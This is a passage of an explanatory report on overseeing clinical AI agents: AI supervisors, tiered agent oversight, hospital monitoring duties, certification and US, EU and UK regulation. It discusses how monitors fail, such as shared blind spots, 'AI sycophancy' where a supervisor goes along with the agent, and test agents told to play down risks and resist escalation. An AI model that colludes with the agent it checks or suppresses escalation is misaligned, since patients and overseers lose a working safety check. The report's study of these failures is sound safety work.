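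The two figures in each cell can't be compared one for one, though, because missing a brain bleed is far worse than taking a needless second look. Even the trade-off in the bottom-right cell might therefore be worthwhile. But the gains are upper limits, since they assume that radiologists always get a flagged scan right, and the AMIE overseers' poor record at editing diagnoses is a reason to expect less. Stanford HAI adds that performance differed by gender, age and race, and that each new task needs its own labelled scans for training.

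### Fixed rules between the model and the patient

In Updoc's design within ADVOCATE, by contrast, the conversational model talks to the patient and proposes actions but has no authority to carry them out. According to ARPA-H, a rules system built by clinicians checks every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect.

Using a rule has advantages over counting votes. A pharmacist can read the rule, and a tester can check it by submitting one dose just below the limit and one just above. The rule will treat the same dose the same way next month. A rule that recalculated the dose from the hospital's own instruction would have stopped the 400 mEq potassium order without relying on a language model to detect the error.

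Rules catch only the problems someone thought to write down, and only when those problems appear in the data the rules receive. The woman on spironolactone passed both rules because neither mentioned trimethoprim. Adding that rule is easy, but it would still fail if the antibiotic appeared only in a scanned letter. The conversational model can also give the rules wrong data. If it records a weight of 150 pounds as 150 kilograms, the rules will apply the protocol for someone more than twice as heavy. Stricter rules would catch more problems, but they would also send more cases back to the clinicians whose time the system was supposed to save.

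A hospital could use both approaches. Updoc's agent would then run under Stanford's supervisor, which has its own rule-based stage, so a prescription might go through two sets of rules. The second set is useful only if it covers problems the first does not.

### Layers of agents

The supervisor can also be built as a small hierarchy. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) models its hierarchy on how a nurse passes a worrying case to a physician, who may pass it to a specialist. One agent recruits the roles that a case needs, and another assigns them to three tiers. Each recruited agent then gives a risk level, a confidence score and its reasoning, and says whether to escalate the case.

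One agent's yes is enough to propose sending the case up a tier, but the agents in the higher tier can decline it and return it with feedback. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the verdict.

With every agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system reached 62.0% accuracy on a set of medical triage decisions, compared with 57.1% for the next best method. On prompts that clinicians and others had written to expose bad medical answers, 64.6% of its responses were appropriate, compared with 60.6%. More than a third of its responses to the second test were still inappropriate. ADVOCATE needs a system that can watch another agent treating patients, which these tests didn't measure because they only had the system answer benchmark questions.

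The more useful findings come from removing tiers or changing which models run them. Removing the lowest tier worsened results the most. Placing the strongest models in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while placing the weakest there made the system less safe. This makes sense because cases that the lowest tier settles by itself never reach the higher tiers.

That result raises a mild concern about Stanford's pipeline, which starts with the check that needs the least computation. The comparison is loose, since Kim and colleagues were comparing language models and a statistical filter may be very good at its narrow job. Still, the result suggests that ADVOCATE's evaluators should test the outlier filter at least as thoroughly as the more impressive auditing agent.

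Kim and colleagues also added agents instructed to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as more of these agents were added, though less than in two rival systems. In a small study with clinicians, adding doctors' feedback raised the system's accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%, a larger gain than the tiers produced on the triage benchmark. Kim and colleagues favour automated supervision, but this result is also some of the better evidence for keeping doctors involved.

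### The supervisor's supervisor

One objection to all these designs is Hurwicz's regress, since the supervisor would need a supervisor of its own. ADVOCATE's rules contain a reply, although nobody in the programme puts it quite this way. A supervisor can be fallible as long as it is different from the agent it watches, so that it fails on different cases, and people can test it and inspect its reasoning.

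ADVOCATE only partly ensures that the supervisor differs from the agent it checks. ARPA-H requires the supervisor to be developed separately, partly to reduce "AI sycophancy", here the risk that the supervisor simply goes along with the agent. But ARPA-H also tells both the agent teams and the supervisor teams not to build a foundation model (the large general-purpose model underneath) from scratch, and it gives them records from the same health systems. The technical requirements do not call for different foundation models, so an agent and its supervisor could share one, along with some blind spots. The brain-bleed monitor shows that even five networks with different architectures can miss the same bleeds as the tool they check.

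The reply is most convincing on testing. A hospital can run 10,000 old cases with seeded errors through an AI supervisor overnight and repeat the test after every software update, which it cannot do with a cardiologist. Such tests cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to insert. LLM judges have so far varied widely in how many of these errors they catch, but a hospital can at least measure how many its own supervisor catches.

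Inspecting the rationales helps with the outputs that the supervisor flags, because a clinician reads those. The rationales for outputs it passes go unread unless somebody samples them. Suppose one in 1,000 passed outputs is harmful. In the health system with 20,000 outputs a day, nearly all of which pass, about 20 harmful ones would reach patients daily. A clinician who read 100 randomly chosen passed outputs each day would find a harmful one roughly every ten days. After some months, the hospital could estimate fairly well how often its supervisor fails, but about 200 harmful outputs would have reached patients by the time the clinician found the first.

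## The view that the hospital should own the monitoring

Somebody has to read those 100 passed outputs a day. Supporters of hospital ownership argue that the hospital should do it, because it has the information to judge them and the power to act. To judge whether a message did harm, the reader needs the patient's chart, knowledge of the clinic's routines and a record of what happened to the patient afterwards, and usually only the hospital has all three. The treating clinician sees one patient at a time, and the vendor sees mainly its own software. The hospital also decides which tools to buy and can disconnect one the same day it finds a problem.

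The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* gives an example of what the wider view adds. A model predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital, and data scientists found its area under the curve (AUC) acceptable. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who will be readmitted above one who won't. The oversight committee then asked how often patients flagged as high-risk were readmitted, and learned that most of the flags were wrong. The AUC doesn't reflect how common readmission is at a given hospital, so a vendor can truthfully report a good AUC for a model whose alerts are wrong so often that nurses learn to ignore them.

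Even the committee's question needs local knowledge to answer. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would be readmitted without help, and the heart failure team prevents 20 of those readmissions. The records now show only 20 readmissions among the 100 flagged patients, so the model looks half as accurate as it was. An outsider might mistake the team's success for poor accuracy and withdraw the model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of how hospitals and researchers evaluate clinical AI after development, describes this effect. It also describes other causes of trouble that are just as local, including differences between scanner manufacturers and changes in how images reach the software. For similar reasons, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* warns buyers that market authorisation is not sufficient evidence that a tool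 is safe in their own setting.

A hospital can also refuse to connect a tool, and some already do. Mass General Brigham's chief information and digital officer told Becker's Hospital Review that the health system has not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents because governance, security and monitoring "have to come first". Northwestern Medicine's early successes with agents have been in administration, documentation and coding, where it can tolerate some error.

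### What ownership involves

Published frameworks agree fairly closely on the hospital's duties. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital body approve each tool's intended use, eligible patients, clinical owner, monitoring measures and process for reporting incidents before deployment. It also recommends that the body keep its own record of the running version. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* adds "circuit breakers" for pausing or rolling back a tool, and objective triggers for withdrawing it. IHI describes organisations that assign each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional as owners.

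These frameworks cover AI tools in general. An AI monitor needs its own entry, and the one below is a made-up example for the potassium monitor.

| Duty | Entry for the potassium monitor |
|---|---|
| Inventory | The versions of the monitor and of the ordering agent it checks, the language model underneath each, and the wards that use them |
| Named owner | The chief pharmacist, supported by a data scientist and an IT lead; someone else owns the agent |
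| Threshold | Each month a pharmacist seeds 50 tenfold dosing errors in a test copy of the record system, and three or more misses trigger a review |
| Escalation path | The on-call pharmacist, then the medical director within an hour, then the vendors |
| Authority to suspend | The on-call pharmacist, at any hour, without asking permission |
| Retirement rule | Withdrawal after two failed reviews in a year, or when the vendor stops supporting the version |

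The agent and its monitor have different owners because anyone who wants the agent to succeed has a reason to loosen the monitor. Recording which language model each one uses would also show whether they share a model, which is easy to overlook when departments buy separately. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* attributes blind spots in safety oversight to separate buying.

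The threshold of three misses is a judgement. A monitor that catches 98% of such errors on average would still reach it in about 8% of months. Research offers little help in choosing a better number, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists which measures should trigger action as an open question.

Suspending a monitor is also harder than suspending an ordinary tool. If the pharmacist switches off the agent, doctors go back to writing the potassium orders, but if only the monitor is off, the agent keeps ordering with one check fewer. The entry therefore also needs a rule for the agent, such as requiring a pharmacist to read each order it drafts until the monitor returns. The hospital would need enough pharmacists on duty to read them.

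An inventory covers only the tools the hospital knows about. TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows* cites a 2025 Wolters Kluwer Health survey in which 40% of healthcare professionals had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. Slow approval is part of the reason, so stricter checks may lead some staff to use AI tools without the hospital's knowledge.

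### Algorithmovigilance and the officer in charge

Algorithmovigilance is the continuing surveillance of clinical algorithms after deployment, modelled on drug safety monitoring. Drug safety staff keep monitoring a medicine after it goes on sale because some harms appear only when many more people take it. Balendran and colleagues (2024) argue that AI oversight should draw on that practice, and El Arab and colleagues take up their argument.

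The case for hospital monitoring is stronger for AI than for drugs, because a brain-bleed detector may behave differently with each make of scanner and again after each update. Safety staff can combine reports on a tablet from hundreds of hospitals because it is the same everywhere, but reports on the detector from other hospitals are a weaker guide to how it works locally.

In practice, algorithmovigilance means collecting much more than accuracy figures. In one programme that El Arab and colleagues describe, Thomas and colleagues (2023) used second readings by consultants, tracked patients who came back, looked for the root causes of errors and compared software versions. Tracking returning patients is especially informative because it can reveal errors that no one flagged, though it works less well if patients return to a different hospital. The review also found that monitoring was more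 useful when staff had a set response to a bad signal. Cook and colleagues (2026), for example, describe changing the rules for routing scans and replacing a model.

The surgeons' white paper would put this work under a chief health AI officer, whose authority across departments could stop surgery, radiology and pharmacy from each buying tools without telling the others. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from the accreditor Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), is less demanding and calls for at least one designated person with technical expertise, "ideally in AI if available".

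The proposed officer would have a conflict of interest if the hospital also expected them to get AI into wide use, because every suspension would count against part of their record. Letting the on-call pharmacist suspend a tool without the officer's consent would reduce the conflict. So would sending incident reports straight to the hospital's board, which, under the guidance, should receive regular updates on AI use and its outcomes.

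### Mount Sinai and Inova

Mount Sinai Health System in New York has more than 100 live uses of AI, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. The health system developed about a third of them itself. The rest include features of its Epic record system, imaging tools and billing software.

Mount Sinai's AI assurance lab is a dedicated team that assesses higher-risk tools and is independent enough to advise against using them. It tests each tool for performance, bias and unintended harm before deployment, makes a recommendation to the governance team, and monitors the tool once it is in use. For a single tool, staff may have to map the workflow, design an evaluation, run the tests and set up continuing checks. This process is thorough, but repeating it across 100 uses is a lot of work.

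Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in production and adds 12 or more a month, a rate that would double the total in about six months. It used to track them in Word documents and spreadsheets. Each vendor's performance reports covered only its own feature, so Inova could not easily compare them.

Both systems now use a commercial platform, Signal 1's AI Management System, which combines the inventory, approval workflow and performance monitoring. Inova had spent about ten months developing it with Signal 1 by the time of the interview. At first, Inova's teams chose data connections and measures separately for each tool, and its chief data and AI officer, Jon McManus, found that they were "reinventing the wheel each time". Inova and Signal 1 then wrote standard sets of measures for different types of AI. For example, they might score a tool that sorts patients into two groups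 on how well it separates them, and a text generator on whether its output is complete and supported by the source.

McManus says these sets cover about 95% of what a tool typically needs, and staff add the rest. Adding tools to the monitoring module still took roughly six to eight weeks. If each tool takes that long, 12 new tools a month would keep between 17 and 22 waiting at any time, either unmonitored or unused.

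Standard measures save time, but they spread any mistake in the standard. Suppose the set of measures for text generators checks a summary against the patient's record, but nothing checks whether the record is correct. Every text tool at Inova would have the same gap, as would those at any other hospital that adopted the set without changes. A platform of this kind is effectively a monitor of monitors, so it needs an owner and a test of its own.

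Inova helped build the product, so it knows the product well but is poorly placed to judge it independently. Mount Sinai's approach is better. Its assurance lab is starting with four very different technologies. Before deciding how widely to use the platform, the health system will judge whether it can at least match the existing process with less staff time. At the time of the interview, this work was about six weeks old and had no results.

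The comparison could still mislead if all four tools happen to work well during the trial. The lab and the platform would then agree throughout, and Mount Sinai would learn how much time the platform saves but not whether it detects failures. The lab could test this by deliberately introducing faults, such as a cut data feed or an outdated software version, and counting how many the platform reports. A hospital that buys the platform because it has no assurance staff can't make this comparison.

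### What the Joint Commission asks for

The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI treats the hospital as responsible for making sure monitoring happens, even if someone else does the work. The guidance covers seven areas, including governance, privacy, bias and training.

| Subject | What the guidance asks for | What it leaves to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Ask how the vendor tested the tool, and whether it will validate it on a sample that represents local conditions | Whether to buy if the vendor refuses |
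| Continuing checks | Test regularly, assess outcomes and build a dashboard, with more frequent checks for tools that drive clinical decisions | How often to test, and which result should lead to action |
| Vendor contracts | Discuss who will monitor, and set up a channel for news of updates and local problems | How to divide the work |
| Safety events | Record them like other patient safety events and share them, without identifying details, through an independent body | Whether to share them at all |

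The guidance's argument for voluntary, blinded reporting is that it lets hospitals learn from each other without a regulatory burden that might hold back innovation. Because reporting is voluntary, a hospital whose monitor has missed a series of overdoses can keep this to itself, unless device law or some other rule requires a report. The lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance as a whole is non-binding.

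CHAI followed it with governance playbooks, which set baseline controls for hospitals to adapt. More than 100 healthcare organisations, including community health centres, helped develop them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. On 1 June 2026 the Joint Commission (2026) launched a certification in the responsible use of AI, open to US hospitals and health systems whether or not it accredits them. The certification covers five areas, including monitoring. It is voluntary and does not validate individual AI products.

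Hackensack Meridian Health, an 18-hospital system in New Jersey, announced on 29 July that it had become the first health system to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*. The process took less than three weeks. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* describes how the commission named the people it wanted to interview, picked tools from the inventory, and examined how Hackensack Meridian evaluated those tools and scored their risk.

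Joel Klein, its chief digital and information officer, suggests that hospitals score clinicians' concerns about a tool as zero for none, two for moderate and three for serious, then add up the scores. This is quick, but it ranks a tool with two moderate concerns, which total four, as riskier than a tool with one serious concern. A hospital using such a score would do well to review any tool that raises a serious concern, whatever its total.

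A consultancy, BENZAIT, also had a part in the first certification. It says in Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification* that it helps run the AI programme of the certified health system, which it doesn't name. Before the review, it helped add procedures for monitoring and for reporting safety problems, and it assembled the evidence for each standard. It also plans to sell AI governance software. Some of the new procedures could have been in use for only a short time when the surveyor read them, though the underlying framework had been in use for four years. Hiring help to prepare for an inspection is not improper in itself.

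The certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a hospital has an inventory, owners and a process. A certified hospital could still have a weak monitor, because the surveyor does not test it.

### How many hospitals can do it

There is little evidence that hospital monitoring protects patients. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026, screened 628 records and found only 18 that met their criteria. A few covered live monitoring, mostly in radiology and in rich countries. The others included governance studies and silent trials, in which a model runs on real patients but clinicians do not act on its output. Researchers now run trials of AI tools themselves, but trials comparing monitoring systems or response pathways were largely absent. The review excluded vendor documents and hospitals' unpublished reports, so hospitals may be doing more than it shows.

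The most recent interviews with US health leaders suggest that AI testing is common but basic. The Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC and the research firm KLAS interviewed 27 leaders in May and June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Of the organisations that used third-party AI, 92% had evaluated it. Only 44% of the leaders reported having a dedicated data platform or environment for testing, and most relied on tools from their record system or a vendor.

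Some organisations used "evaluated" to mean checking whether a workflow ran properly, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and drift over time. When asked how they judge an AI tool's value, most leaders named efficiency and productivity, and clinical outcomes ranked lower. A group of 27 is also far too small to compare large hospitals with small ones. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 44% would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 28% to 63%.

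Clinicians report less governance than their leaders do. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll of 355 US doctors and nurses, published by Wolters Kluwer Health and summarised in TechTarget's *Survey*, 27% said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. About a third of those who knew of a policy, or roughly 9% of everyone polled, knew of guidelines for checking the output. Some hospitals may have policies that their staff have never seen, but such policies do little to help a nurse reading an AI summary.

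IHI's contributors say these gaps exist because most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring, and because no off-the-shelf product continuously tracks performance, compares patient groups and detects drift. Inova's ten months of joint development suggest they are right that no such product exists.

### Whether small hospitals can own their monitors

A rural hospital with 25 beds and an IT department of three cannot staff an assurance lab as Mount Sinai can. If owning the monitoring requires such a lab, the view works only for large systems. Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that Joint Commission leaders designed the certification for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. The guidance also lets hospitals scale their monitoring to the setting, use existing quality and safety committees, and get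 outside help.

Scaling down reduces the paperwork, but a small hospital would still have too few cases to tell reliably whether its detector has gotten worse, and more staff would not change that. Suppose it sees 20 brain bleeds a year and its detector normally misses 10% of them, or two. If the hospital investigates whenever there are four or more misses in a year, it will investigate needlessly in about 13% of years. If the detector gets worse and misses 20%, there will still be fewer than four misses in about 41% of years, and the hospital will not investigate.

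A hospital could share the work of monitoring. IHI mentions academic partnerships and outside consultants, and a regional hub could go further by employing data scientists for a group of hospitals and pooling their results. Ten hospitals like this one would together see 200 bleeds a year. If the detector's miss rate doubled at all of them, expected misses would rise from 20 to 40 a year, and the hub would almost certainly notice.

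But if the rate doubled at only one hospital, say because of a new scanner, the total would rise from 20 to 22 and nobody would notice. A hub would need to sort cases by scanner, software version and type of patient, and even then it might miss a problem confined to one small hospital. The hospital would still have to tell the hub about the new scanner. It would also have to keep the power to suspend the tool, because the hub's staff won't be on site to deal with problems at night.

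Vendors could do more of the monitoring instead, since they have the engineers and can compare results across customers. The Joint Commission and CHAI accept monitoring by a vendor if the contract specifies who does what. But a vendor that monitors its own product has an interest in finding it sound, and the hospital may see only the measures the vendor chooses to display. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* sensibly allows vendors to supply documentation and updates but keeps the hospital responsible for authorising the tool locally and overseeing it. A small hospital could at least test the vendor's monitor with a few deliberate errors each month, which takes a pharmacist and a test copy of the record system but no data scientist.

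A hospital that can't manage even this can decline to use the tool. That is the safest course when patients already have good care without it, but a much harder choice in a county with no cardiologist, where turning down a heart failure agent may leave patients with no specialist advice between visits.

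## The view that regulators and independent evaluators should check the monitors

A hospital that cannot test a monitor has to rely on somebody else's test, usually the vendor's. Supporters of outside oversight think that even a well-staffed hospital should not be the final judge of its own monitors, because it has reasons to avoid finding their faults. Suppose a pharmacist seeds 200 dosing errors and the monitor misses 40. The hospital has to replace a product it has paid for, put pharmacists back on checking orders, and work out which past patients to contact. It could have avoided all of this by not running the test. The vendor has even more to lose, since a fault found at one hospital threatens sales to all the others.

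Some faults are also too rare for one hospital to notice. A monitor might fail on one potassium order in 20,000, always when the patient takes a particular uncommon drug. A hospital with 5,000 such orders a year would see one failure every four years and would probably record it as a one-off. Even a hub serving ten hospitals would see only two or three a year. Across 400 hospitals there would be about 100 failures a year, and an analyst with all the reports could see that they involved the same drug.

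A hospital that finds the fault can disconnect only its own copy. It cannot read the vendor's complaint files or make the other 399 hospitals disconnect theirs. A regulator with the right powers can demand the files and take the product off the market.

### Central and local oversight

According to The Regulatory Review's summary of his argument, Price distinguishes central from local oversight. Federal agencies and medical organisations provide central oversight by writing national rules and by testing and monitoring products. Hospitals provide local oversight by testing AI systems in their own clinical environments.

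Some faults in an algorithm show up only when someone compares hospitals, which no hospital can do with its own data alone. Price cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that did well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment. Cases like this are the best evidence for local oversight, since a national approval based on the first hospital's data would have misled the others. But the algorithm would also have passed a local test at the first hospital.

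Central reviewers have often lacked the information to make that comparison. According to Price, fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial demographics of their datasets. A hospital could rarely tell from an approval whether the developer had tested the tool on patients like its own.

Price thinks both kinds of oversight leave too much to clinicians. FDA guidance expects them to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment", and small hospitals without support staff also rely on them for local testing. He would have the FDA and groups such as the Coalition for Health AI test how products perform with minimal clinician oversight, and have experts audit random samples once the products are in use. For a monitor, the test would measure how many errors reach patients when nobody reads the orders after it. That figure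 would be more useful to a hospital whose clinicians have forty orders waiting than one from a test with attentive, unhurried reviewers.

Outside evaluators have their own incentives, though. In the EU, a device manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to certify products. A notified body that fails too many products may lose customers. ADVOCATE avoids this problem because ARPA-H, not the developers, pays the outside evaluator.

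### United States: when a monitor is a medical device

In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software, but only if the software meets all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and measuring instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
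- It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The Act has no separate category for monitors. The positions in the table apply its wording to some examples and are not FDA rulings.

| Monitor | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks that check a brain-bleed detector | Device | They analyse scans |
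| A potassium monitor that flags an order and shows the blood result and dosing rule | Probably exempt | The clinician can check its reasoning |
| The same monitor with the power to block orders | Probably a device | It acts on the order as well as advising |
| A dashboard that counts a tool's alerts for a hospital committee | Probably not a device | It does not guide any patient's care |

So a vendor may be able to avoid FDA review by removing a monitor's power to block. The monitor would then depend entirely on a busy clinician reading its warning, which Price objects to. In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its guidance on decision-support software. It no longer plans to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. A monitor that advises 40 mEq of potassium instead of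 400 might well benefit from this change.

The manufacturer of a medical device can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended updates, how the manufacturer will test them, and their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. This is sensible for software that changes often, but each plan covers only one manufacturer's product. If one company updates a prescribing agent within its plan, the updated agent may produce a kind of error that another company's monitor has never processed. The hospital may be the only party that runs the two products together.

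After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that the device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. If the potassium monitor fails to flag the 400 mEq order and a nurse stops it at the bedside, the hospital does not have to report the near miss, and the manufacturer may never hear of it. If the patient is harmed, staff may blame the agent or the clinician and never ask why the monitor did not flag the order.

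Reports also do not show how many orders a monitor has checked, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Twelve reports would be alarming for a monitor that had checked 10,000 orders, but not necessarily for one that had checked ten million. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use, including how to detect drift (a change in patients, practice, data or software that alters how well a system performs). The request did not require anyone to collect or publish error rates, so a hospital cannot use it to obtain them from a vendor.

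### European Union: who must monitor, and from when

The EU AI Act divides the main duties for a high-risk AI system between the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys a monitor is normally the deployer.

| Duty | Who holds it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Building the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
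| Human oversight in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Assigning people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Watching how it operates, and suspending use and alerting the provider and authorities if it appears to present a risk |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life |

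The Norwegian Directorate of Health gives hospitals more practical guidance. They can run each new version of a model on a fixed test dataset, track changes in the input data, and record where the model's predictions differ from patients' outcomes. The directorate adds that highly autonomous systems need more extensive monitoring.

The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices, although device law already does. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for devices to 2 August 2028. It also set a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. Taylor Wessing reports that industry groups had wanted devices to comply through device law alone, but the final compromise kept them under both sets of rules.

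The delay could discourage vendors from improving their monitors. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a transitional rule under which high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that launches a monitor in July 2028 could therefore keep it outside the high-risk rules by leaving the design largely alone. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule, which may apply to some monitors in public hospitals.

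Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest.

A monitor is high-risk in its own right if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that device needs assessment by a notified body. Stanford's brain-bleed monitor would probably meet both conditions if someone sold it in the EU, because it analyzes scans and indicates to a radiologist how far to trust a diagnosis. A monitor built into a prescribing agent could qualify as the agent's safety component. A dashboard that only tracks how quickly a tool returns results probably would not.

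The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the component's intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. The new wording excludes quality control of matters unrelated to safety, but Taylor Wessing reads the definition as still covering any component whose failure would endanger health. A vendor therefore should not be able to exclude a dose checker by calling it quality control. That label would be more plausible for a monitor that checks whether discharge letters follow the hospital's preferred format.

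Systems that combine models with fixed rules are harder to classify. The trade group MedTech Europe has asked the European Commission whether an entire system of this kind counts as AI or only some of its components, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The answer would matter for Stanford's supervisor in ADVOCATE, which is one such system.

A monitor of clinicians may also have to meet the earlier deadline for the high-risk rules, 2 December 2027. The stand-alone category covers workforce management, so the monitor could fall under those rules if a hospital used its records to evaluate doctors' performance.

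### United Kingdom: approval in stages

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

The commission wants the MHRA to introduce staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and fuller authorisation would depend on its real-world results. Monitoring would continue for as long as the model is in use. The public would be able to look up a product's safety information, including adverse incidents. According to HTN's *National Commission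 into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission also recommends more regular performance reports and fines for manufacturers that break the law.

A public record of incidents would help with the incentive problem, because a hospital could learn about other hospitals' trouble with a monitor before buying it. But it would depend on people filing reports. According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, many clinicians in the commission's call for evidence did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices, already covers AI devices. A monitor with no reports therefore isn't necessarily safe, since its users may not know about the scheme.

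The government's acceptance did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) sets out the MHRA's timetable, with draft guidance on planned software changes due by December 2026, and a consultation on which software counts as a device and a detailed roadmap both due by spring 2027. Arnold & Porter report that a health bill would also create the power to set up a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself. This would make it less dependent on assessors that manufacturers hire.

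Even this plan leaves much of the monitoring to hospitals. Under the commission's recommendations, contracts would specify which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital each provide, partly to stop the whole burden falling on frontline staff. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the commission, says the "real test" will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to use and monitor AI safely. If it does not, the MHRA will have poor data for deciding when to use its stronger powers.

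### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah began a form of staged autonomy in January 2026 with Doctronic's AI system, which renews prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

In the process The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes, a patient confirms their identity and answers a chatbot's questions about their medicines and medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy, or transfer the patient to a Doctronic doctor. It may not handle controlled substances, change treatment plans or start new prescriptions.

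The scheme reduces physician review in three stages. Healthesystems reports the patient numbers for the first two, and Fortune (2026) reports the later 10% check.

| Stage | Cases covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Later patients | A check of 10% of interactions |

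Fortune instead describes the first stage as 250 renewals in each category of medication. If the stage covered 250 patients in total, each renewing one drug, the 192 drugs would average about 1.3 patients each, far too few to reveal a problem with most of them. Even after stage two, the average would be only 6.5. If there were ten categories, Fortune's version would require doctors to review 2,500 renewals before the system could handle all ten alone.

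The pilot's terms require Doctronic to file a monthly report on renewal requests, the number the system accepted or denied, and the supervising physician's decisions. Utah's Department of Commerce has released results from the first five months, according to TechTarget. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew.

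At those rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. In stage one, a physician can stop those 65 before they reach the pharmacy. In stage two, the physician would see them only afterwards. In stage three, a random 10% check would include only six or seven of them. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the renewal would have harmed anyone, but much depends on having a physician review renewals before they reach the pharmacy.

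The reviewing physicians also work for Doctronic, so the 91% figure isn't independent evidence. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has started an independent review. It will be a better test if the reviewers decide each request without seeing the AI's recommendation than if they are asked to approve or reject it.

The state's medical licensing officials say the pilot took them by surprise, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). Their board asked the state to suspend it. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the AI policy office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That was a fair answer about stage one, but it doesn't address the later stages, which are the ones that would save physicians time. As of August 2026 the pilot was still in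 stage one, although Doctronic's founders had told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

Utah can relax its own prescribing rules but cannot waive federal device law. The federal exemption for decision-support software covers advice to health professionals, so a system that renews a prescription before any professional sees it does not seem to qualify. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side."

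### What outside bodies cannot see

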